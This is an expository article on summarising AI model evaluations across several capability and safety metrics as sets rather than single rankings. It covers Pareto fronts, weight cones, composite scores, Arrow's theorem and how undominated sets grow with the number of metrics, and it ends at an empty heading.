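# Set-valued summaries of AI model performance across several safety and capability metrics

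## Why several metrics give only a partial order

A set-valued summary of AI model performance reports test results as a set instead of one number or one ranking. The set might contain the models that no other model beats outright, or the range of ranks a model could plausibly have. Such summaries are useful when evaluators test the same models on several things, such as writing software, refusing dangerous requests and avoiding false statements, and the tests rank the models differently. Any single ranking then depends on the weight given to each test, and often nobody has agreed on the weights.

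A model is the AI system under evaluation. A metric is one measured quantity, flipped if necessary so that higher is better. A model's score profile is the list of its scores on all the metrics.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from December 2025, reports how the leading models did on the center's own tests, with the results averaged into a text index, a vision index and a risk index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on text and vision but ninth on risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second on text and vision and had the best risk result, 33.6 on a 100-point scale where lower is safer. Each model beats the other on at least one index, so the three indexes alone don't establish which is better overall.

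Conflicts like this are common, and some are not due to chance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, cites recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy and gains in privacy reduced fairness. How much conflict to expect also depends on why the evaluator uses several metrics. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons. The metrics can all approximate one thing that is hard to measure directly, such as accuracy that holds up when the data are slightly wrong, or they can measure different things, such as accuracy and computing time. Metrics usually conflict more in the second case.

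### Five models and three metrics

The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 80 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. On capability and safety alone, B dominates D because it scores 80 to D's 70 on both, and A, B, C and D all dominate E. Two models are incomparable when each is better than the other on at least one metric. A and B are incomparable because A leads by 10 points on capability but trails by 20 on safety. The other incomparable pairs are A and C, B and C, A and D, and C and D. Dominance on these two metrics therefore ranks only five of the ten possible pairs.

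A ranking rule that may leave some pairs unranked is a partial order. *On Multivariate Quantiles Under Partial Orders* (Belloni and Winkler, 2011) gives the standard definition, which has three conditions. Every profile is at least as good as itself. If one profile is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Two profiles that are each at least as good as the other must be identical. This last condition holds for profiles but can fail for models, since two different models may have the same scores. A relation that meets the first two conditions is called a preorder.

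In a diagram of the order on capability and safety, better models are higher, and a line runs down from a model to one it dominates. A, B and C are in the top row, and E is alone at the bottom. Lines run from B to D, from D to E, and from A and C directly to E. There is no direct line from B to E because the path through D already shows that B dominates E.

The top row is the undominated set, or Pareto front: the models that no other model dominates. For the December 2025 dashboard, it would have been Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, since every other model was behind Opus 4.5 on all three indexes. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) reports language models in this form. It uses human votes on pairs of answers, collected through July 2025, and identifies three models as undominated on code, math and following instructions.

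Their definition is slightly more lenient than the usual one because it drops a model only if some rival is strictly better on every metric. If D's safety score were 80, the same as B's, the usual definition would still drop D, but theirs would keep it. The argument for leniency is that a user who cares only about safety would have no performance reason to reject D and might choose it on price.

When honesty is added as a third metric, E ranks first on it, D second, A third, B fourth and C last. Any model that ranked below another on both of the first two metrics therefore ranks above it on honesty. B no longer dominates D, and no model dominates E. All ten pairs are incomparable, so the undominated set contains all five models, including one that is worst on both capability and safety.

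### Weights and ordering cones

The common way to rank incomparable models is by a weighted average. A weight vector is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each metric, that sum to one and set how much each metric counts. With only capability and safety, capability has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*. Model A then averages 60 + 30*w* and C averages 90 − 30*w*. B, D and E stay at 80, 70 and 50 whatever *w* is, because each has two equal scores. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the models go through four rankings, with ties at the values of *w* where the ranking changes.

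| Weight on capability | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | C, B, D, A, E |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | B, C, A, D, E |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | B, A, C, D, E |
| Above 2/3 | A, B, D, C, E |

B is above D in every row, and E is last in every row. No other pair keeps the same order in every row. These are the same five pairs that dominance ranks. For any scores, requiring agreement under all non-negative weights gives the same order as comparing models metric by metric. If one model is at least as good as another on every metric, no non-negative weights can put it behind. Conversely, a model that is ahead or level under all weights must be ahead or level on each metric, because the possible weights include those that put all the weight on a single metric.

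The same idea works when only some weight vectors are admissible. The resulting order ranks a pair exactly when all the admissible vectors agree on it (Hamel and Kostner, 2017, *Cone distribution functions and quantiles for multivariate random variables*). An evaluator who narrows the range of admissible weights can therefore rank more pairs. For example, if a panel decides that capability should count for between 40% and 60%, only the two middle rows of the table remain possible. B then beats every other model, so the undominated set shrinks from three models to B alone. A and C both beat D, and only the pair A and C remains unranked.

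The panel's range of weights determines the ordering cone, the set of score differences that count as improvements. Moving from D to A gains 20 points of capability and loses 10 points of safety. If every weighting were allowed, this move would not count as an improvement, because someone who cares only about safety would be worse off. It does count under the panel's range, because even at capability's lowest weight, 40%, the gain adds 8 points to the weighted score and the loss subtracts 6. Under this range, a one-point loss on either metric requires a gain of at least 1.5 points on the other to make up for it.

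The set of improvements is called a cone because any positive multiple of an improvement is also an improvement. On a graph with the differences in the two metrics as axes, the improvements therefore fill a wedge that opens outward from zero. If all weights are admissible, the wedge is the quarter of the graph where neither score falls. Narrowing the range of weights widens the wedge, so more pairs can be ranked. The panel's range gives a wider wedge than the quarter, and a single fixed weight vector gives half the graph, in which case every pair is either ranked or tied.

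Hamel and Kostner (2024), in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, ranked a cohort of students on two metrics, average exam mark and credit points. When they required the mark to count for between 70% and 80% of the weight, an outlying student with a low average mark rose in the ranking. The wider cone creates what they call "compensation opportunities", where a surplus on one metric can offset a deficit on the other, and someone has to decide how large a surplus is enough.

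A drawback of limiting the range of weights is that the resulting order depends on how each metric is scaled. If someone redefines a point of safety, exchanging 1.5 points of capability for one point of safety becomes a different trade-off. Dominance, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores on each metric, so stretching the safety scale or taking logarithms of it doesn't change which models dominate others.

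Choosing exact weights without a reason for them is one way to create false precision, which means reporting a finer distinction than the data and the declared assumptions support. An equal-weight average of all three columns in the first table gives B 75 points, A 73.3, D 71.7, C 70 and E 60. This ranks all five models, although none dominates another. With 60% of the weight on honesty and 20% on each of the other metrics, the order becomes D, A, B, E, C.

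Because of sampling noise, even a ranking on a single metric can be falsely precise. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a leaderboard of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, where two models were tied for first place at 79.2%. They re-ranked the models on 5,000 smaller random samples of the tasks. For both leaders, the middle 80% of ranks ran from first to sixth. Thirteen models ended up in the top tier.

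### What the reported set contains

Set-valued methods differ in what their sets contain. The undominated set contains models, while a quantile set contains all score profiles that reach a given quantile under every admissible weight vector. A quantile set can include a profile that no model in the example has, such as 75 on capability and 75 on safety, so its size does not directly measure how many models are good.

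Other set-valued summaries give each model a set of possible ranks. If capability and safety can be weighted in any way, B can rank first or second, D third or fourth, and A and C anywhere from first to fourth, while E is always fifth. The rank intervals on SWE-bench Verified are also sets of possible ranks, but their spread comes from the choice of tasks. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) builds such "rank-sets" from pairwise comparisons of models, some made by people and some by a strong language model. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a model's set of ranks is wider when the data leave more of its pairwise comparisons unsettled.

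A set can also contain whole rankings. The four rows of the weight table form one such set. The partial order alone requires only that E be last and B be above D, which allows twelve complete rankings. Weighted averages of these scores can produce only four of them. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) compares optimizers, the algorithms that search for the best settings of a system, on many test functions and treats the partial order from each function as a data point. The method then measures how central each order is among all of them, which identifies the most typical order and the outliers.

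Two models are incomparable when each scores better than the other on at least one metric, and more testing will not change that if the scores are right. A pair can also be unresolved, rather than incomparable, when the test for a single metric is too short, and more questions may then settle the order. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a partial order with unresolved pairs for 395 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the full test, one model scored higher than the other in 77,802 pairs. The method had certified 86% of those orderings halfway through the questions and 99.6% by the end.

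### Which population a quantile refers to

A quantile is a value that a given share of some population does not exceed. This definition is simple for one metric, but with several, "does not exceed" requires an order on profiles. Belloni and Winkler trace the disagreement over multivariate quantiles to "the lack of a natural ordering in a multidimensional setting". Before choosing an order, the evaluator has to choose the population, and there are two candidates for AI models.

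One is the pool of competing models. In the example, four of the five models, B included, score no higher than B on capability, which puts B at the 80% mark. Removing D and E from the comparison lowers B to two out of three, although B itself has not changed. Hamel and Kostner's student ranking is relative in the same way, since it compares students only with others in their cohort. Such a quantile suits a buyer who must pick from the models on offer, but it is a poor guide to whether any of them is safe enough to use.

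The other population is the set of test items given to one model. B's safety score of 80 could be the average of 80 on every item, or of 100 on four items in five and zero on the rest. The 10% quantile over items is 80 in the first case and zero in the second. A quantile over the pool, computed from average scores, is the same in both cases, and for safety the difference between them may matter more than the average.

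Jansen and colleagues work with the second kind of population. They ran seven classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, on 80 data sets, which gave each classifier 80 profiles of accuracy, training time and test time. They then compared the whole distributions of those profiles using a form of stochastic dominance, in which one classifier dominates another if it does at least as well on average under every admissible way of valuing the results.

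Analysts must also choose whether to treat a benchmark's test items as a sample or as the whole population. Xu and colleagues treat the 500 software tasks as a sample from a larger supply of possible tasks, so the ranks stay uncertain even after every model has attempted all of them. *Rank Confidence Sequences* treats the benchmark's own questions as the population. Little uncertainty remains once the models have answered them all, which is one reason the method could certify nearly every ordering by the end.

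## How results are reported now and what a composite score adds

Published test results often appear as a leaderboard that ranks models by a single number. This number is typically a composite score, which combines several metrics, usually by a weighted average. Building one takes four steps: orienting the metrics so that higher is always better, normalising them to a common scale, weighting them and averaging them. Each step adds a judgment that isn't in the test results.

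### Four steps and four judgments

Orienting metrics means flipping some of them so that higher is always better. This is trivial for error rates, but for other metrics the direction depends on preference. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on accuracy, speed and answer length, and counts shorter answers as better. A user who wants thorough explanations would orient that metric the other way. A plain refusal rate has no correct orientation, because it combines good refusals, such as refusing to help with a weapon, with bad ones, such as refusing a harmless medical question.

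Normalising puts the metrics on a common scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports some results as percentages and others as Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. Its *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)* converts the ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000, so a 400-point lead becomes 20 points on a 100-point scale. Dividing by 1000 instead would make it 40 points and double those tests' influence on any average.

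A common alternative rescales each metric so that the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the five-model example, capability and safety both range from 50 to 90, while honesty ranges from 60 to 80, so rescaling makes one point of honesty count as much as two points of capability or safety. With equal weights on the rescaled scores, A, B and D tie at 0.58, although B leads on the raw scores. The rescaled scores also depend on which models are included. Without C, D ranks first with 0.61.

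*COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) reports a real case in which normalisation determined the ranking. It re-ranks 14 methods for training one network on five tasks at once. Researchers in that field often score a method by its average percentage change from a reference method. Here the reference had almost no error on one task, so tiny differences on that task became very large percentages. As a result, the average over all five tasks ranked the methods in exactly the same order as that task alone.

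Choosing the weights is the most visible judgment in a composite score, and equal weights are also a choice. Gordienko and colleagues take six metrics from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, and four of them are variants of accuracy, so equal weights would give accuracy two-thirds of the total. The research group Epoch AI fits the weights for its Epoch Capabilities Index with a statistical model, which replaces a panel's judgment with the model's assumptions.

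Averaging lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another at a constant rate. With equal weights, a model that scores 100 on capability and 20 on safety ties with one that scores 60 on both. Someone who thinks 20 on safety is disqualifying needs a different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores.

### Every model can come first

The choice of weights can change how the five models rank. With weights of 0.6 on capability and 0.2 each on safety and honesty, A's composite is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 + 12 + 14 = 80, the highest of the five. The table gives the composites for this and four other weight vectors.

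| Weights on capability, safety, honesty | A | B | C | D | E | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 80 | 77 | 66 | 71 | 56 | A |
| 1/3 each | 73.3 | 75 | 70 | 71.7 | 60 | B |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 68 | 77 | 78 | 71 | 56 | C |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 72 | 71 | 66 | 73 | 68 | D |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 77 | E |

The winning sums in the other rows are:

- B: (80 + 80 + 65) / 3 = 75
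- C: 12 + 54 + 12 = 78
- D: 14 + 14 + 45 = 73
- E: 2.5 + 2.5 + 72 = 77

Some of the five wins are easier to defend than others. E comes first only if honesty gets more than 80% of the weight. If someone drew the weights at random, with every combination equally likely, A would come first in about 37% of draws, B in 25%, C in 21%, D in 13% and E in 4%. These percentages describe the example's geometry, and they would matter to a decision only if every weighting were equally reasonable.

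Researchers have also used random weights on real benchmarks. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) weighted the individual questions in a benchmark instead of metrics. They drew 100,000 sets of weights for each of four benchmarks and re-ranked models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 with each set. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, a summarising test, fewer than 0.01% of draws reversed any pair.

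The even split on ANLI mainly shows that the two models were almost tied, because random weights largely average out over 1,200 questions. The experiment measures sampling error more than it reflects a dispute about values. Ailem and colleagues got larger shifts from deliberate weighting schemes. When they grouped questions that models tended to get right or wrong together and reweighted within the groups, some models moved five places in the ranking.

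### Kimi K3 on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. One of the tests, AA-Omniscience, consists of knowledge questions that a model can decline to answer. K3 got 46% right, compared with 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. The AA-Omniscience Index, which combines the two measures, improved from 6 to 18.

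The two models are incomparable on accuracy and hallucination rate because each is better on one of them. The index ranks them by fixing how much a gain on one metric counts against a loss on the other. Artificial Analysis adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for hallucinations, and does neither for refusals. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many correct answers as incorrect ones.

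The published figures are consistent with each other if the index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. On that reading, K2.6 answered about 26% of all questions wrongly and declined about 41%, while K3 answered about 28% wrongly and declined about 26%. K3 attempted many more questions, and nearly all of the net increase was in correct answers.

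If a wrong answer cancels one right answer, K3 is clearly better. K2.6 comes out ahead only if a wrong answer cancels roughly nine right ones, though rounding in the published figures makes that number imprecise. The models nearly tie under a different composite, which gives equal weight to accuracy and the hallucination rate, flipped so that higher is better. K2.6 then scores 47 and K3 scores 47.5. This second formula suits a user who can't check the answers and cares about what a model does when it doesn't know. When K3 doesn't know, it gives a wrong answer about half the time, compared with about two times in five for K2.6.

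Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (April 2026) attributes that model's index score mainly to its low hallucination rate, down from 65% in the previous version. K2.6 thus got its score largely by declining to answer, while K3 improved on it by getting more questions right. Readers can't see this difference from the scores of 6 and 18 alone.

Comparing composite scores from different dates requires knowing which version of the composite produced each. On the company's broader composite, the Intelligence Index, K2.6 scored 54 in April. In July, K3 scored 57, which Artificial Analysis described as a 13-point gain over K2.6, so K2.6's score must by then have been about 44. At least one component had changed in the meantime. K2.6 was rated 1520 on the April version of GDPval-AA, a test of office work, and 1190 on the July version.

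### What safety reports contain

Anyone who wants to reweight a composite needs its component scores and enough detail to know what they measured. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that checks published results for this detail. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. This criterion is strict, since an unreported limit on answer length is enough to fail it. But for tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the record never included the evaluation plan or its limits.

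Independent checks were also rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. A composite built from such scores can change with the choice of source, even if the weights stay the same.

An evaluation card links each score to a five-level path: a family of benchmarks, a composite if there is one, the individual benchmark, the subset used, and the metric. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, shows that the score is the accuracy on one subset. Four signals accompany the scores, covering whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other reports of it used the same set-up.

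Reuel and colleagues give no grades, pass marks or rankings in their cards. They do offer a plain-language summary, because the policy staff they interviewed had little time for technical detail and wanted clear conclusions, but those readers still have to weigh the results themselves.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for keeping different kinds of safety evidence separate. They used public evidence to score ten models on seven scales from 0 to 1. One scale measures capability. Four measure behaviour: resistance to a single attempt to get past the model's safeguards, resistance to 100 such attempts, resistance to telling users what they want to hear, and privacy. The other two, transparency and auditability, cover what the developer discloses.

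| Model | Capability | Resistance to 100 attempts | Behaviour, average of four | Disclosure, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.745 | 0.835 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.695 | 0.670 |
| Llama 4 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.665 | 0.500 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.655 | 0.330 |

Gemini 3 leads Mistral Large 3 by 0.04 on average behaviour. Averaging all six safety scales raises the lead to 0.14, and the increase comes entirely from disclosure. A regulator may have good reason to reward disclosure, but the larger gap would mislead a company choosing a model that will face persistent attackers, because Mistral Large 3 is ahead on resistance to 100 attempts.

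The numbers are weak evidence about these models because Ulurmak and Kurban estimated 13 of the 70 basic entries, and the tests behind the others used different attacks and judges. They report that only two of the ten figures for 100 attempts came directly from a published value, and neither is for Llama 4 or Mistral Large 3. They present the exercise as an illustration and decline to rank the models.

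A broader argument is that safety benchmarks should be treated as a normative process, in which people openly decide what ought to count. Someone has to decide which answers are harmful, how much worse a dangerous answer is than a needless refusal, and whether good paperwork can offset bad behaviour, because more testing won't settle these questions. On this view, a benchmark should name the people who made these choices and give others a way to contest them. Ulurmak and Kurban ask more narrowly that the weights be justified by the decision at hand. Measurement remains a factual matter under either demand, since an estimated entry can be wrong and agreeing on weights won't correct it.

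### The case for one ranking

People who use AI models eventually have to choose one, and Javaloy and colleagues point out that any choice implies a trade-off between metrics, whether or not the chooser states it. Declining to publish a ranking leaves that trade-off to each reader, who may handle it badly. Their example uses 2,148 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with scores on six performance tests and a figure for carbon dioxide emissions. Of these models, 487 are not dominated by any other, and hardly anyone will read that many score profiles.

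COPA, their method, produces a ranking from trade-offs that the user sets. It first replaces every score with the share of models that do better on that metric, so 0 is best. The user then gives each metric a weight *w* and chooses a number *p* of at least 1. If *u* is the share of models that do better, COPA picks the model with the smallest value of

(Σ (*w* × *u*)^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where the sum runs over the metrics. With *p* = 1 this is a weighted average of ranks. As *p* grows, the worst weighted rank counts for more, and at infinity nothing else counts. The weights have a direct reading. If one metric has weight 0.75 and another 0.25, a place in the top 25% on the first is worth as much as a place in the top 75% on the second.

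Javaloy and colleagues compared several methods of choosing a model, giving equal importance to average performance and emissions. A weighted sum selected a model in the top 1% for performance but only the top 87% for emissions. A classic method that divides each metric by its maximum selected GPT-2, a 2019 model that emits almost nothing and scores 6 out of 100. COPA selected a version of Qwen2.5-7B that was in the top 18% on both.

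In the five-model example, equal weights and an infinite *p* put D first because at most two models beat it on any metric, while each of the others has a metric on which at least three models beat it. D is a reasonable choice for someone who cares more about avoiding a serious weakness than about having a great strength.

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so on a test where a hundred models score within a point of each other, a one-point difference can move a model a hundred places. Like any quantile, a rank only compares a model with others in the pool, so it can't show whether the model is safe enough to use. COPA users can address this second problem by first excluding models that miss a fixed limit on the original scale, as Javaloy and colleagues did with a cap on unfairness in a classifier.

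### Letting each metric vote

A ranking can do without normalised scores and weights if it compares models in pairs and counts a model as beating another when it does better on more of the metrics. In the five-model example, A beats B on capability and honesty, B beats D on capability and safety, and D beats A on safety and honesty. These results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three.

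Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. They searched sets of three metrics and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking models by their average position across the metrics prevents cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed. GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus overall, although neither model's results had changed. The researchers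 found such reversals in 44 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this type avoids every such problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn two or more rankings of at least three options into one complete ranking. If a rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings, it cannot meet all of these conditions:

- If every metric puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
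- The overall order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two.
- No single metric always decides the overall order.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Ranking by average position always produces one but breaks the second condition. Arrow's theorem does not cover a weighted average of raw scores, because the theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the scores, and a weighted average also uses the size of the gaps between them. But a weighted average needs a normalisation and a set of weights.

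The theorem's weak point, for benchmarks, is the demand that a rule work for every combination of rankings. Real metrics produce only some combinations. *Beyond Arrow* gives three patterns under which majority voting always yields a complete ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions:

- **Single-peaked.** The models fit on a line so that each metric has one favourite position and ranks models lower the farther they are from it on either side.
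- **Group-separable.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric puts one group entirely above or entirely below the other.
- **Near-consensus.** Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The results for the first two patterns require an odd number of metrics and go back to the economists Duncan Black and Ken-ichi Inada. In the subject of human aging, for example, a later version of GPT-4 is best on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed and an earlier version of GPT-4 on length. The earlier GPT-4 fits between the other two on a line, and it beats each of them on two of the three metrics. Models A, B and D in the five-model example can't be placed on such a line, because the middle model should never come last of the three, and D is last on capability, A on safety and B on honesty.

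Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of three to six HELM metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figures for combinations of three metrics show that the result depends heavily on the metrics used.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
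| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

This is weaker support for single rankings than the headline figure suggests. Two nearly identical accuracy metrics will almost always outvote an efficiency metric, so the ranking in the second row is consistent largely because it is a ranking by accuracy. None of the six metrics measures safety, but the third row is closer to the problem safety evaluators face, and one in five of its cases has no consistent ranking. The randomly chosen sets also contained only three to five models, and consistency became rarer as sets grew.

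When no pattern holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority results form a ranking anyway. If they don't, the evaluator looks for one model that beats every other. If there is no such model, the evaluator reports a set instead of the single ranking the method was designed to justify. This set is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, which is A, B and D in the five-model example. They applied the procedure to 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results. Forty gave a full ranking, 21 more had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a set smaller than the full list of models.

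### A small portfolio of rankings

Publishing a few rankings is a compromise between publishing one ranking and publishing a full table of scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena uses a Bradley–Terry model to give each AI model a single strength score. The difference between two scores determines the probability that one AI model beats the other. When Moondra and colleagues fitted one such ranking to about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 AI models, it gave the actual winner a probability above 70% in only about 11% of votes.

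They then fitted separate rankings to groups of votes, divided by language, language family, task and combinations of these. This produced 389 rankings, including the global one. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability. To build a portfolio, an algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then keeps adding the one that covers the most remaining votes until it reaches a target. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. With a related method, they found six models that covered twice as many votes as the global top six.

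It is easy to read too much into the 96%, because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the portfolio predicts it, and nobody has to know in advance which one. Two rankings in opposite orders, with wide gaps between the models, would cover nearly every vote even if users had voted at random. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings, and some groups had as few as 50 votes.

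The better evidence for real disagreement is that grouping votes by language separated the models much more sharply than grouping them at random, while grouping by task alone did not. Because the data don't identify voters, the analysis could not distinguish disagreement between users from inconsistency in a single user.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single ranking but changes the requirement that its top models must meet. It describes two populations of users that split their votes identically on every pair of models. In the first, 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In the second, opinions are more mixed, and everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Bradley–Terry ranks *a*, *b* and *c* as the top three for both populations, which leaves 40% of the first population with the three models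 they like least.

Their rule is that, for every *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users should prefer some model outside the top *k* to every model inside it. In simulations based on Arena data for 20 models, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke this rule for the top four and the top five in some settings, and the new rankings never did. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For the better-understood of their two ranking algorithms, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 64 times the target, so it sets no effective limit for a list of 20 models. Their algorithms must also choose which pairs each user compares, so they can't run on existing votes.

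Arena's votes record what users like, so neither method measures how safe models are. But the covering idea also applies to safety metrics, with weight vectors in place of voters. In the five-model example, recommending only B guarantees a composite score within 15 points of the best, whatever weights a reader prefers. A shortlist of A, C and D always contains a model within 5 points of the best, even though it leaves out B, which has the highest composite score at equal weights.

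## The undominated set and how it grows with the number of metrics

Comparing every pair of score profiles and deleting each model that another one dominates leaves the undominated set. This takes 190 comparisons for 20 models and about 2.3 million for the 2,148 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is still little work for a computer.

A common shortcut goes through the models once and keeps a running list. If a listed model dominates the next one, the method discards the new model. Otherwise it adds the new model to the list and removes any listed models that the new one dominates. *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2005) analyses this method along with several faster ones. Take the five example models on capability and safety, in the order E, D, A, B, C. E starts the list, D replaces E, A joins, B replaces D, and C joins, which leaves A, B and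 C. The method never has to compare B with E, because B dominates D and D dominates E.

### What the set leaves out

Whatever non-negative weights a reader chooses, at least one model with the highest composite score is in the undominated set. But some models in the set don't have the highest composite score under any weights. Suppose a new model F scores 70 on capability and 84 on safety. No other model dominates it. F has a higher composite score than C only if capability gets more than 37.5% of the weight, and a higher one than B only if capability gets less than 28.6%, so no weighting puts F first. F can still be the right choice for someone who requires at least 82 on safety and then wants as much capability as possible.

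Members like F are common. *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2015) proves that in large random pools with *d* metrics, at least (*d* − 1)/(4*d* − 2) of the undominated points win under no weighted average. This minimum is one in six for two metrics and approaches one in four as metrics are added.

The set also doesn't show how good its members are or how much they differ. All five example models are undominated on the three metrics, and they would still be if every score were halved. E is in the set because it scores 5 points higher than D on honesty, even though it scores 20 points lower than D on each of the other two metrics.

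One way to add this information is the hypervolume, the share of all possible score profiles that at least one member matches or beats. On capability and safety, A, B and C cover 76%. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses hypervolume to compare ways of designing harnesses, the code that surrounds a language model and builds its prompts. Its method reached a hypervolume of 0.481 on accuracy, safety and token cost, against 0.362 for a method that used only accuracy. Hypervolume also involves hidden judgments about where each scale starts and how it spaces its scores. Removing B from the example lowers the hypervolume by 4 percentage points and removing either A or C lowers it by 6, although B has the best equal-weight average.

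### Growth when metrics are independent

If a model's ranks on different metrics are independent and there are no ties, one model beats another on all *d* metrics with probability 1/2^*d*. The reverse is equally likely, so the two are comparable with probability 2^(1−*d*), which is 1/2 for two metrics and 1/512 for ten. Belloni and Winkler describe this decline as a possible "curse of dimensionality" for comparisons.

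We can calculate the expected size of the undominated set by sorting the models from best to worst on the first metric. The model in place *i* can be dominated only by the *i* − 1 models above it. With two metrics, it is undominated if it has the best score on the second metric among the top *i* models, which has probability 1/*i*. For 20 models, the expected number of undominated models is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6.

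The same argument works for more metrics. If *U*(*d*, *n*) is the expected number of undominated models among *n* models on *d* metrics, then *U*(1, *n*) = 1 and

*U*(*d*, *n*) = *U*(*d* − 1, 1)/1 + *U*(*d* − 1, 2)/2 + … + *U*(*d* − 1, *n*)/*n*

Godfrey and colleagues use this formula to predict how long their algorithms will run. The table gives the formula's values for a pool of 20 models and for a pool the size of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

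| Independent metrics | Chance that two models are comparable | Expected undominated, of 20 | Expected undominated, of 2,148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 7.3 | 35 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 14.2 | 225 |
| 7 | 1/64 | 17.9 | 660 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 19.7 | 1,460 |

A simpler approximation, (ln *n*)^(*d*−1)/(*d* − 1)!, appears in much of the literature. It is meant for huge pools with few metrics, so it can be badly wrong for model comparisons. For 20 models and ten metrics, it predicts 0.05 undominated models, but there is always at least one.

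The undominated set becomes useless when there are so many metrics that it includes almost every model. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) shows that a typical model goes from probably dominated to probably undominated at around ln *n* metrics, where *n* is the number of models. This is about 3 metrics for 20 models and 8 for 2,148. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) shows that dominance almost disappears from the whole pool at about 2 log₂ *n* metrics, or 9 for 20 models and 22 for 2,148. Doubling the number of models raises the second threshold by only two metrics, so testing more models does little to offset a long list of metrics.

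### Correlation and conflict

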